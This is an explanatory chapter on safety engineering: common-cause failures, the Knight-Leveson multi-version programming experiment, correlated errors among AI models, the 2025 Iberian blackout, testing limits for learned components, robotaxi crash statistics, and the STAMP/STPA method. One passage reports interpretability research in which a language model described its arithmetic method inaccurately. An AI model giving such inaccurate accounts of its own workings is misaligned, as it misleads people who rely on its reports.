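Perrow's doubts about redundancy have a simple numerical form. The figure of one in a million for losing both cooling pumps assumed that they fail independently. The beta factor, written β, is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause which disables its twins as well. If Q is the probability that one pump fails, then βQ is the shared part and (1 − β)Q the separate part. Cooling is lost if the shared cause strikes or if both pumps fail separately:

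P(no cooling) ≈ βQ + [(1 − β)Q]²

With Q = 0.001 and β = 0.1, this comes to

0.0001 + 0.0009² = 0.0001 + 0.00000081 = 0.00010081,

or about one in ten thousand. The plant is a hundred times more likely to lose cooling than the first calculation suggested, and the shared cause accounts for more than 99% of the risk. Under independence a third pump would bring the figure down to one in a billion. Here it brings it from 0.00010081 to 0.00010000, an improvement of less than 1%. The model is a little hard on the third pump, because it assumes that a shared cause always disables every pump. But β does not have to be large to matter. Even at one in a thousand, it doubles the original one in a million.

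Dulac and colleagues describe a three-engined Lockheed L-1011 that lost oil pressure in all three engines while flying out of Miami in the 1980s, because mechanics had left the sealing rings off all three oil plugs they had just installed. Testing any one engine design would not have revealed this problem, just as testing a single pump cannot reveal β. Engineers have to estimate β from records of joint failures, which are rare. An analyst can still include a shared cause in a fault tree as another event with its own probability.

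### The Knight-Leveson experiment

Identical copies of a program share every bug, so a second copy gives no protection against a programming mistake. N-version programming is meant to avoid this problem by having several teams write the program separately from the same specification. The versions run together, and a voter takes the majority's answer. If the versions fail independently, a majority will rarely be wrong.

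Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested that condition. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases, with a different set for each so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them. The experimenters then ran all 27 on a million further cases and compared the 241 results for each case with those of a heavily tested reference program.

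Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. Let p₁ to p₂₇ be their failure rates. If the programs failed independently, the probability that none fails on a given case would be P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇), and the probability that more than one fails would be 1 − P₀ − P₁, where P₁ is the probability that exactly one fails. With the measured rates, this comes to about 126 cases in a million, but Knight and Leveson counted 1,255. In two of those cases, eight programs failed together.

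About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers, for instance, compared the cosines of angles where the specification called for comparing the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's limited precision. The programmer with the most experience of such systems made several of the shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working independently make mistakes in the same places.

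Algirdas Avižienis, who had helped to invent N-version programming, and several of his former students criticized Knight and Leveson's experiment. They argued that N-version programming is a disciplined process, and that the experiment had measured a casual one with classroom programmers. Avižienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, describes the disciplined process as including rules to isolate the teams and requirements for diversity. The critics also cited their own study of six programs, in which the teams removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair of those faults was identical.

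In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that they had followed the method as its inventors had published it, and that their programs failed less often than those in any of the critics' studies that reported failure rates. Counting identical faults could not show whether programs fail independently, since different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The rival study had not tested for independence. A NASA group that included one of the critics did test for it, on 20 other programs, and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

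Knight and Leveson had the stronger argument about independence. Their data also show that voting helps, and they did not conclude that it is useless. The average program failed on 0.0007 of cases and the average group of three on 0.00004, a roughly seventeenfold improvement. If failures were independent, the measured rates would imply about 0.000001 for a group of three, an improvement of more than 600 times.

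Mark Joseph, one of the critics, argued that a voting system gives a wrong answer only if its versions make similar errors, whereas Knight and Leveson counted a failure whenever a majority was wrong in any way. Their method is right for a system that has to keep working, but Joseph's distinction deserves more credit than it got because some systems can stop safely. Swedish railways ran two signalling programs side by side and turned the lights red whenever the programs disagreed, so a disagreement delayed trains rather than causing a collision.

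### Correlated errors between AI models

AI systems have made it easy to produce many versions of a program. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with the original specification, using AI coding agents instead of students. The agents, built on models from several companies, produced 48 acceptable programs in three programming languages. More than one program failed in 429 of a million test cases, whereas 115 such cases would be expected if the programs failed independently.

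Most of the failures came from one mistake in geometry. The programs had to find the smallest circle that encloses three points, but many computed the circle that passes through all three, which is much larger when the points form a long, flat triangle. Agents from different companies made this mistake, in all three languages.

Ron and colleagues still conclude that voting is worthwhile, because the mean number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Much of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times. Without it, the mean for single programs would have been about 173. The share of systems that never failed rose from 56% to 68%, which is useful but far less than it would have been if the programs had failed independently.

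Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models solve 224 programming problems, chosen to be neither too easy nor too hard. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When the same model wrote all five, the figure was 24%. Changing the wording of the prompt made almost no difference. They also report that failures overlap more on edge cases, such as inputs of maximum size. That finding is less certain, because their score grows with the number of tests and there were about twice as many edge cases as ordinary ones.

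Shared errors also occur outside code. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among fifteen models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model in forecasting real events had an average correlation of 0.77.

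What such a correlation costs is easy to work out. If n forecasters have errors with the same variance σ², and each pair has correlation ρ, then the error of their average has variance

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

If each forecaster's error has variance σ², the average error of three independent forecasters has a variance of a third of σ². If their errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.77, the variance is 0.85σ², and adding more forecasters with the same correlation cannot bring it below 0.77σ². The models compare poorly with people, whose errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, but part of any such correlation is luck, because every sensible forecaster errs in the same direction when an unlikely event happens.

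It isn't clear whether better models will be more likely to fail in the same way. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinctive failures. The findings may both be right, since the first study used multiple-choice questions and the second used programs. Anyone using one model to check another will have to measure how much their errors overlap on that task.

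### The Iberian blackout

Devices can also share a cause of failure because they all respond to the same condition. That condition was high voltage on 28 April 2025, when more than 50 million people in Spain and Portugal lost power.

Voltage on an alternating-current grid depends on reactive power, which moves back and forth between lines and equipment without delivering energy. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage. Generators and large coils called shunt reactors can absorb it to lower the voltage.

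The trouble began with something else. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a detailed account of the panel's final report, power on the grid oscillated twice in the half hour before the collapse. Operators reduced exports to France and switched extra lines on. This calmed the oscillations, but it left the lines more lightly loaded, so the voltage rose. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors when the voltage dipped during the oscillations, and reconnecting them was a manual job. At 12:32 the voltage was still within limits. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing on the findings, and Power Magazine give the sequence that followed:

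| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Large renewable plants cut output by about 500 MW; smaller wind and solar plants lose 208 MW; net demand on local networks rises by 317 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, removing 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, removing 928 MW |
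| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe; automatic systems cut off customers |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops |

Each plant that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, so its loss pushed the voltage up further and triggered the next disconnection. The coupling was so tight that only 24 seconds passed between the disconnection of the Granada transformer and the separation from France.

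Several steps in this sequence involved no component failure. Spanish rules required renewable plants to absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, so when output fell, absorption fell too, just when more was needed to hold the voltage down. The operators followed an agreed protocol when they damped the oscillations. The shunt reactors worked, but nobody could reconnect them in time. The automatic scheme that cuts off customers worked as designed, but it was meant for a shortage of generation. Cutting off demand unloads the lines, which can make an overvoltage worse.

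At other links in the chain, plants did not meet their specifications, though nothing had to break. Some had their overvoltage protection set to trip below the required threshold, or without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. Several large conventional generators delivered the required reactive power less than 75% of the time. These count as component failures, and inspectors could have found them by checking each plant separately.

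A third group remains unsettled. Nobody knows why the 208 MW was lost in the first minute. Modern Power Systems reported after the panel's factual report of October 2025 that the cause of most of the trips in the five provinces was also unknown. ESIG's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) puts the high-voltage side of the Granada transformer at 417.9 kV, inside the normal range, while Enlit reported that the protection acted on the 220 kV side.

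Grid operators plan by the N-1 criterion, which requires the grid to survive the loss of any single element, such as a line or a power station. Digital Substation reports that, by the operators' calculations, the grid met this criterion that morning. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, attributed the blackout to cumulative circumstances far beyond the criterion. That is true, but many of the losses had the same trigger once the voltage had risen. Treating them as independent repeats the error of multiplying the two pumps' probabilities.

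There had also been warnings. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) describes repeated overvoltages and disconnections before that day. It adds that the schedule for 28 April included fewer voltage-controlling generators than on any other day recorded in 2025, and that operators made more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning. EPRI, an American research institute, did this work for Iberdrola and Endesa, which own Spanish power stations. These companies and the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, would each rather see attention fall on the other.

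Perrow had classed power grids as linear systems. Damping oscillations in a way that helps create the conditions for an overvoltage looks more like the behaviour of a complex system, so either he misclassified grids or they have changed since 1984. The interactions could still be analysed, however. The panel's simulations indicate that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, and that more heavy rotating machinery would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronised with the rest of Europe. To run such a simulation beforehand, engineers would have needed the protection settings that plants actually used, and data on rooftop solar panels that grid operators mostly could not monitor or control.

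## Components that cannot be fully specified, explained or tested

An opaque component is one whose behaviour nobody can fully specify, explain or predict, even when it is tested alone. The main example today is the trained neural network. An engineer could have visited the Spanish solar plants and read off the protection settings that the grid simulations lacked, but an opaque component has no such remedy. Even before considering interactions, the analyst lacks a dependable description of the part to combine with the others.

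### Software that follows its instructions

Conventional software is much less opaque. Anyone with the source code can read it, and it does not wear out. When it contributes to an accident, it has usually carried out its instructions, but they were wrong for the circumstances.

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after lift-off in June 1996. Its navigation unit ran code from Ariane 4 that converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, so the number overflowed and the unit shut down, as its designers had specified for such an error. The backup unit ran the same code and had already shut down for the same reason. The official inquiry found that the unit's specification did not include Ariane 5's trajectory. Testing the unit against that specification could not have exposed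 the problem.

In *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical, Embedded Systems*, Robyn Lutz (1993) examined 387 errors that engineers found while testing software for the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The errors that affected safety came most often from differences between the written requirements and what the spacecraft actually needed, and from misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the system. Coding mistakes also matter, as the Knight-Leveson experiment showed. The claim that software causes losses mainly through its requirements is most convincing for heavily tested code, because testing removes departures from the specification but leaves errors in the specification itself.

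### The semantic gap

In *Mind the Gaps*, Burton, Habli and colleagues (2020) define the semantic gap as the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they have specified. Ariane 5 had a narrow gap that one more requirement would have closed. The gap is much wider when a machine takes over a task that people do by judgement. In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) give the example of driving from York to London. A human driver decides the details on the way, but the developers of a driverless car have to transfer all those decisions to the machine, and nobody can list them all.

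Machine learning gets round the missing list by using examples. Developers collect N inputs xᵢ, such as camera images, with the desired outputs yᵢ, and adjust the network's internal numbers w to make the average error small:

(1/N) × Σ L(f_w(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f_w(xᵢ) is the network's output for input xᵢ, and L scores how bad a wrong output is. This formula and the examples are the only exact statement of the task. They do not directly constrain the network's output for inputs outside the sum. L also scores overlooking a child as no worse than overlooking a dustbin, unless the developers build in the difference.

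A network can therefore do well on its examples for a reason nobody intended. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals. The networks often did worse on images from a hospital they had not been trained on, and they could identify almost perfectly which hospital system an image came from. Since pneumonia was much more common at one hospital than another, recognising the hospital helped to predict the label in training. This shortcut satisfied the written task, "predict the label", but was no use at other hospitals.

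### Harm without a broken part

A performance limitation is a limit on how well a component does its task even when it works exactly as built. For example, a camera may see poorly when it faces a low sun, and a detector may miss one pedestrian in 1,000. Burton, McDermid and colleagues (2021), in *Safety, Complexity, and Automated Driving*, describe how such limits build up in a driverless car. The sensors are inaccurate for physical reasons, the algorithms that interpret their data are imprecise, and the car's own movements change what other road users do next, which the car must then interpret.

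The main case is the death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. An Uber test car hit a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. As the car approached, its software classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its prediction of her path and began another. It calculated 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was unavoidable, but Uber had designed it to suppress braking at that point, to avoid emergency stops for objects that were not there. Uber relied on the safety driver to take over, but she was watching her phone. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking so that it would not conflict with the system under test.

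Burton and colleagues fairly describe the failure as an emergent property of car, driver, pedestrian and road layout, but the accident is weaker evidence against ordinary analysis than it first appears. *The Safety of Autonomy* separates errors in a machine's picture of the world from decisions that would be bad even if the picture were perfect. The changing classifications were errors of the first kind, and a learned component's limitations could well produce them. But engineers decided to suppress the brakes and disable the backup, and reviewers would have found those decisions in a conventional review if they had asked what happens when the safety driver looks away.

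The limitations are worst in conditions where training data is sparse or absent. A network gives an answer to any input of the right size, and it can assign high confidence to that answer even when the image is unlike anything in its training. A pump also behaves unpredictably outside its rated temperature range, but its manufacturer can state that range in degrees. No comparable scale exists for how much a street scene differs from the training images.

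Investigators also cannot trace a neural network's misclassification to a readable rule in the way that the Ariane inquiry traced that failure to a conversion that overflowed. Engineers can reproduce the error by rerunning the network on the same image, but the output comes from a very long sum in which no single term is wrong. They usually add examples and retrain the network, which also changes its behaviour on other inputs.

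A recall at Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, shows that even a clearly stated rule can be hard to enforce. Some of its cars slowed or stopped for school buses with flashing red lights and then drove past them. Waymo updated the software and said in November 2025 that every affected vehicle had received the remedy. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after that date and that the US road safety regulator is examining whether the remedy was adequate. The cause is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether a learned component was responsible.

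### The 3/p rule

An engineer who cannot specify or explain a component can still test it from the outside. Suppose it fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below p, the engineer needs enough trials that a component with probability p would have got through them all no more than 5% of the time:

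(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so n is about 3/p. For the cooling pump that fails on one start in a thousand, this means about 3,000 starts without a failure. One failure during the test raises n to about 4.7/p, and two failures raise it to about 6.3/p.

The civil aircraft target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours requires three billion hours of testing. This would take one copy of the system, running day and night, about 342,000 years, and ten thousand copies about 34 years.

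In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued that testing cannot feasibly show that software is reliable enough for life-critical use. They also examined two apparent shortcuts. Engineers can record how failures become rarer as they remove bugs and extrapolate the trend, but they would have to extrapolate far beyond the data. They can also use N-version programming, which runs several separately written versions of a program, but confirming that the versions fail independently at the very low rates required would take as much testing as measuring the software's reliability directly.

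Aviation regulators leave software out of the calculation of failure probability. Instead, they require a development process that is stricter when a failure would be worse. Airliners have a very good safety record under this approach. But the process relies on tracing every line of code to a written requirement, which isn't possible for a machine-learned component because its behaviour isn't written line by line.

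### What the driverless miles show

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND applied the rule to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Americans died on the road at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, so by the 3/p formula the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving continuously at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. The report made road testing look hopeless as a way to prove safety before release.

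Waymo released its cars anyway, and by the end of June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. The total in March was a little over 220 million, according to Waymo (2026), so at that pace it would have passed 275 million in July.

This does not meet RAND's condition of no deaths. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a turning Waymo in September 2025, was thrown into the path of another car and died. A second man died in August 2026 in Dallas, which is outside the areas in Waymo's count, after a car hit him and caused him to hit a Waymo (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026). Neither death suggests bad driving by the robotaxi, but RAND's figure for human drivers also includes deaths that the driver did not cause. One death raises the requirement to 435 million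 miles, and two raise it to 578 million. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes.

Crashes that happen more often give a much clearer answer:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

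The first row amounts to about three crashes in 271.3 million miles, where human drivers would have had about 58. The 95% upper limit for three crashes is 7.75/271.3, or 0.029 per million miles, which is still only about a seventh of the human rate.

Waymo produced these figures itself, but from crash reports that it must file with the regulator and anyone can check. One objection is that empty cars have nobody inside to injure, and *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's Californian miles carry no passenger. Waymo answers that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and the reduction in crashes that deploy airbags is the same size. This is a good answer, but a harder problem is that people leave many minor crashes unreported. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for this, but the national estimate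 it uses may not fit the cities where it operates.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) took a different approach to the reporting problem in *Rise of the machines*. They work with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund. They read the narratives of crashes involving driverless and supervised cars from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each to the police. On that basis, Waymo's driverless crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* adds that injury crashes were 81% less frequent, and that the crash rate ranged from 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix to 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The judgements are subjective, and the mileage figures still came from Waymo. But a third approach, based on insurance claims, also found large reductions,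 according to the review of earlier work in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). There is now good evidence that these cars crash less often than people in the places where they drive.

Waymo's comparison with human drivers is about averages, and some failures barely affect an average. In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo that was not cleared for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane, where there was no shoulder. More than two minutes later, an SUV steering round it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. The comparison leaves this crash out because nothing touched the Waymo. It also leaves out human drivers who cause a crash without being hit, so the omission need not favour either side. But a low crash rate is weak evidence about the harm a vehicle causes through other people's reactions. Of 78 serious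 crashes that Understanding AI reviewed, 48 began with another vehicle hitting a Waymo from behind, and most of the robotaxis' own mistakes involved stopping in the wrong place or for too long.

Rare situations have a similar effect. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) describes cars that drove past ramp closures into roadworks.

The miles are also not independent trials, because every car in a fleet runs much the same software. For a fault that affects the whole fleet at once, a thousand cars driving for a day are closer to one trial than to a thousand. In early April 2026, robotaxis of the Chinese service Apollo Go stopped across Wuhan at about the same time, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have resulted. Apollo Go had reported more than 118 million driverless miles by then.

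One company's record also does not carry over to another's system. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track. It showed 6 of the 14 driving competencies they looked for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly a thousand times as often as an average human driver. A few hundred miles can be enough to show that a system is unsafe, and the long test distances required by the 3/p rule are needed only to show that a system is safe.

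### Using evidence from before the test

The rule ignores what engineers knew before the test, and defenders of learned components object that engineers always have some prior knowledge. Design reviews, simulation and the record of earlier versions all provide evidence, and Bayesian statistics can include it. But few assessors can honestly state a complete probability distribution for a new system's failure rate.

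Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues set out in 2011, asks for less. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a car's rate of fatal accidents is at most 0.1 per 100 million miles and will not commit to anything about the other 10%. The method assumes the least favourable case that fits this statement. It puts the 90% exactly at 0.1 and the 10% just above the target of 1.09, where a failure-free record does least to rule it out. After n miles without a death, the odds that the car meets the target are

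(0.9/0.1) × e^((1.09 − 0.1) × 10⁻⁸ × n)

A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so n = ln(19/9) / (0.99 × 10⁻⁸), or about 75 million miles instead of 275 million. An assessor who is only 50% sure at the start needs 297 million, more than under the simple rule, and one who is already 95% sure needs none. The safety argument therefore depends mostly on the prior evidence, and someone has to justify the 90%. For an aircraft, an assessor who starts out 90% sure that the rate is a tenth of the target still needs about 95,000 years of testing.

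Staged release limits the damage a system can do while evidence about its safety accumulates. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, showed that if nothing is known beforehand, a system with T hours of failure-free operation has a probability of T/(T + t) of running another t hours without failure. That probability is 91% for a further tenth of the time already logged, but only 50% for an equal further time. An operator who expands in small steps therefore never relies much on performance beyond what has been tested. Waymo started small but expanded in large steps. Its driverless miles in San Francisco rose from 70,000 in 2022 to 13.5 million in 2024, according to figures cited by Teoh and colleagues. Each software release is also a somewhat different system, so evidence from older versions applies to it only if the changes were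 harmless.

Developers can gather evidence before release by running a component in shadow mode, where it receives real inputs but controls nothing. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, warn against condensing such data into one failure probability. For example, a detector might miss one pedestrian in 100,000 in clear weather and one in 100 in heavy rain. If 1% of encounters happen in heavy rain, it would miss about one in 9,100 overall. In a city where 10% do, it would miss about one in 1,000, which could not be predicted from the first overall figure alone. CUBICS keeps a separate estimate for each combination of conditions, with a measure of its uncertainty, and weights the estimates by how often each combination occurs. This reveals gaps in the data but does not fill them, and rare combinations may have hardly any data.

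### Looking inside the component

Neural network verification aims to replace testing with proof. One common approach starts with a range for each input and calculates, layer by layer, the range of values each neuron can take. If the lowest possible score for the right answer is higher than the highest possible score for any wrong one, no input in the range can cause an error. If the ranges overlap, the program splits the inputs into smaller regions and tries again, which can take exponentially long.

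In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) used a related method on experimental networks that advise unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. They proved, for example, that most of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching. The proofs cover every input in the stated range, including those nobody would think to test. They were possible because each network had only about 300 neurons and five inputs, all physical quantities such as distance and speed. Nobody can write down which sets of pixel values from a camera contain a pedestrian, so the semantic gap limits proof as much as testing. Verifiers can handle much larger image networks, but they usually prove only that small changes to one particular picture leave the answer unchanged.

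Interpretability researchers try to find out how a network reaches its answers. If they fully succeeded, an engineer could review a learned component like other software. But some popular tools have turned out to be unreliable. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested methods meant to highlight the parts of a picture that influenced a network's decision. When they replaced the network's learned numbers with random ones, several methods still highlighted much the same parts, so the highlighting could not have been explaining what the network had learned.

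Later methods trace the steps of a computation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined how a model from the AI company Anthropic adds 36 and 59. One path in the network estimates the sum while another works out its last digit. When asked for its method, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school. Anyone relying on that account would have misunderstood how the component works. The researchers reported that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

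Engineers can use such findings to identify a bad mechanism, like recognising the hospital instead of the disease, and test for it or remove it. Showing that no bad mechanism exists is much harder because it requires an account of everything the network does, and an explanation of one decision covers only a small part of that.

### Standards for unsafe behaviour without a fault

ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for electronic safety, covers hazards caused by malfunctions. It does not cover a camera that cannot make out a white lorry against a bright sky, because the camera has not malfunctioned. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). It deals with hazards caused by an incomplete specification or a component that does not perform well enough, including when people misuse the vehicle in foreseeable ways.

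The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Engineers look for triggering conditions, such as low sun or an unusual load on a trailer, that turn a limitation into dangerous behaviour. They can then improve the sensor, change the function, or restrict where and when the vehicle may use it. Tests of known scenarios check whether the changes worked. Engineers look for unknown scenarios through long drives, random simulation and reports from vehicles in service, so that they can make the hazardous ones harmless. The hazardous scenarios involving Waymo vehicles at school buses and ramp closures became known on public roads.

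Nobody can count the hazardous scenarios that remain unknown. The manufacturer has to set a criterion for acceptable risk and argue that the remaining risk meets it, which for rare, severe accidents again requires testing on the scale of 3/p. McDermid and colleagues describe standards of this kind as goal-setting, with methods identified only in broad terms. This leaves room for new techniques, but it also lets two companies follow the same standard while doing very different amounts of work.

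ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both standards to components built with AI. Developers use it to derive requirements for the component from the vehicle's safety requirements, such as how far away the component must detect a pedestrian and how often it may fail. It calls for the data to have its own requirements, to be checked for gaps and errors, and to be maintained over time. It also calls for a safety argument and for measures during operation, including monitors that check for inputs or outputs outside the expected range.

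A data requirement that the proportion of pneumonia cases be the same for every hospital would have removed the X-ray networks' shortcut. But to think of that requirement, someone would already have had to suspect that a network might learn to recognise the hospital.

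## Safety as a control problem: STAMP and STPA

An engineer can start to prevent a hazard before knowing what might cause it. A train designer, for example, can decide that the doors must never open while the train is moving, then ask what would keep them shut and how that could go wrong. Leveson based an accident model on this idea, the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP). In STAMP, losses happen when a system's controls fail to enforce the constraints that keep it safe, such as the requirement that the doors stay shut while the train is moving.

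Leveson developed STAMP after trying to extend existing accident models. Most of these describe a chain of events, each leading to the next, and several researchers had added layers above the chain to cover management and culture. In *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*, Leveson (2004) reports applying her own three-layer version to eight aerospace accidents. The layers made omissions and bias easier to detect but gave little help in choosing which events and conditions to include, so she concluded that she needed a different kind of model. STAMP still includes component failures, as one of several ways control can break down.

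### The control loop

In a control loop, a controller issues control actions that affect a controlled process, and it receives feedback about that process through sensors or reports. On a train, a computer (the controller) might send an "open" command (a control action) to the doors (the controlled process). A signal that the doors have locked would be feedback. A controller can also be a person or a board of directors.

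Every controller needs a process model, which is its representation of the current state of the process. In software this may be a few variables, and in people it is usually called a mental model. The controller chooses its actions by applying rules or judgement to this model. If the model stops matching the actual process, the controller can cause a loss even when it follows its rules perfectly.

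NASA's Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in 1999 because its software had an incorrect process model (Leveson and Thomas, 2018). The software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the landing legs detected the ground. The sensors also produced false signals when the legs unfolded, but the software requirements did not mention this. The process model changed to "landed" while the spacecraft was still 40 metres up, and the software shut down the engines.

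Missing feedback can be as harmful as false feedback, as happened with the relief valve at Three Mile Island. In a less serious case at the University of Graz, pilots kept breaking the pedals of a flight simulator, although the same pedals lasted in real aircraft. A real aircraft's nose dips slightly as it stops. The simulator did not reproduce the dip, so the pilots braked harder and longer than necessary. A software change would remove the problem, which stronger pedals would only have hidden.

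Several loops can also go wrong together. When a Tupolev airliner landed softly in a crosswind in Moscow in 2012, the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate. The thrust reversers, which redirect engine thrust to slow an aircraft, therefore stayed locked, as they are meant to during flight. The pilots assumed that the reversers had deployed and increased engine power to stop sooner, which pushed the aircraft forwards until it hit a highway embankment. Both the automation and the crew had a wrong process model, and each error made the other more dangerous.

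### From the machine to the regulator

Most controllers are controlled by other controllers. In aviation, air traffic control instructs the crew, the crew sets the automation, and the automation moves the brakes and flaps. Control actions go down this hierarchy and feedback comes up. Airline managers and regulators are at higher levels. Their control actions include budgets, training rules and certificates, and their feedback includes audits and incident reports.

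Leveson draws one hierarchy for the organisations that develop a system and another for those that operate it, with links between them. For example, a manufacturer has to tell operators what it assumed about maintenance in its safety analysis, and operators have to report what happens in service. A manager's process model can become inaccurate, as a computer's can. A chemical plant manager may wrongly believe that the operators on duty are trained for a restart.

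"Control" here includes law, insurance and workplace culture as well as interlocks and procedures. An arrow in the diagram means only that one party has the authority and the means to direct another. The second party does not always have to obey. For example, a crew may refuse an instruction that would endanger the aircraft.

### The four steps of STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the hazard analysis method built on STAMP. Leveson and Thomas divide it into four steps:

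1. The people with a stake in the system name the losses they want to prevent. The analysts then list the hazards that could lead to those losses and turn each hazard into a constraint on the system.
2. The analysts draw the control structure, with its controllers, control actions and feedback.
3. They examine each control action and find the circumstances in which it would lead to a hazard. The result is a list of unsafe control actions.
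4. They work out loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might take an unsafe action, or why a safe action might not have its intended effect.

A control action can be unsafe in four ways. The controller may fail to give it when the system needs it, or give it when doing so causes a hazard. It may give the action too early, too late or in the wrong order. If the action lasts for some time, like braking, the controller may stop it too soon or continue it too long.

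Leveson and Thomas call these four categories provably complete. That is plausible, because a controller either gives a command or does not, and a command can only be wrong in its content, timing or duration. But an analyst who uses all four categories can still miss unsafe control actions, because the same command can be safe in one situation and dangerous in another, and the analyst has to think of those situations.

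### A worked example: the train doors

Thomas (2013), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, a doctoral thesis that Leveson supervised, applies the method to an automatic door controller. The losses are injuries to people who fall out of the train, are hit by a closing door, or are trapped inside during an emergency. Three hazards could lead to them:

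- H-1: the doors close on someone in the doorway.
- H-2: the doors open while the train is moving or outside a station.
- H-3: people cannot get out in an emergency.

Inverting a hazard gives a constraint. From H-1, for example, it follows that the doors must not close on anyone.

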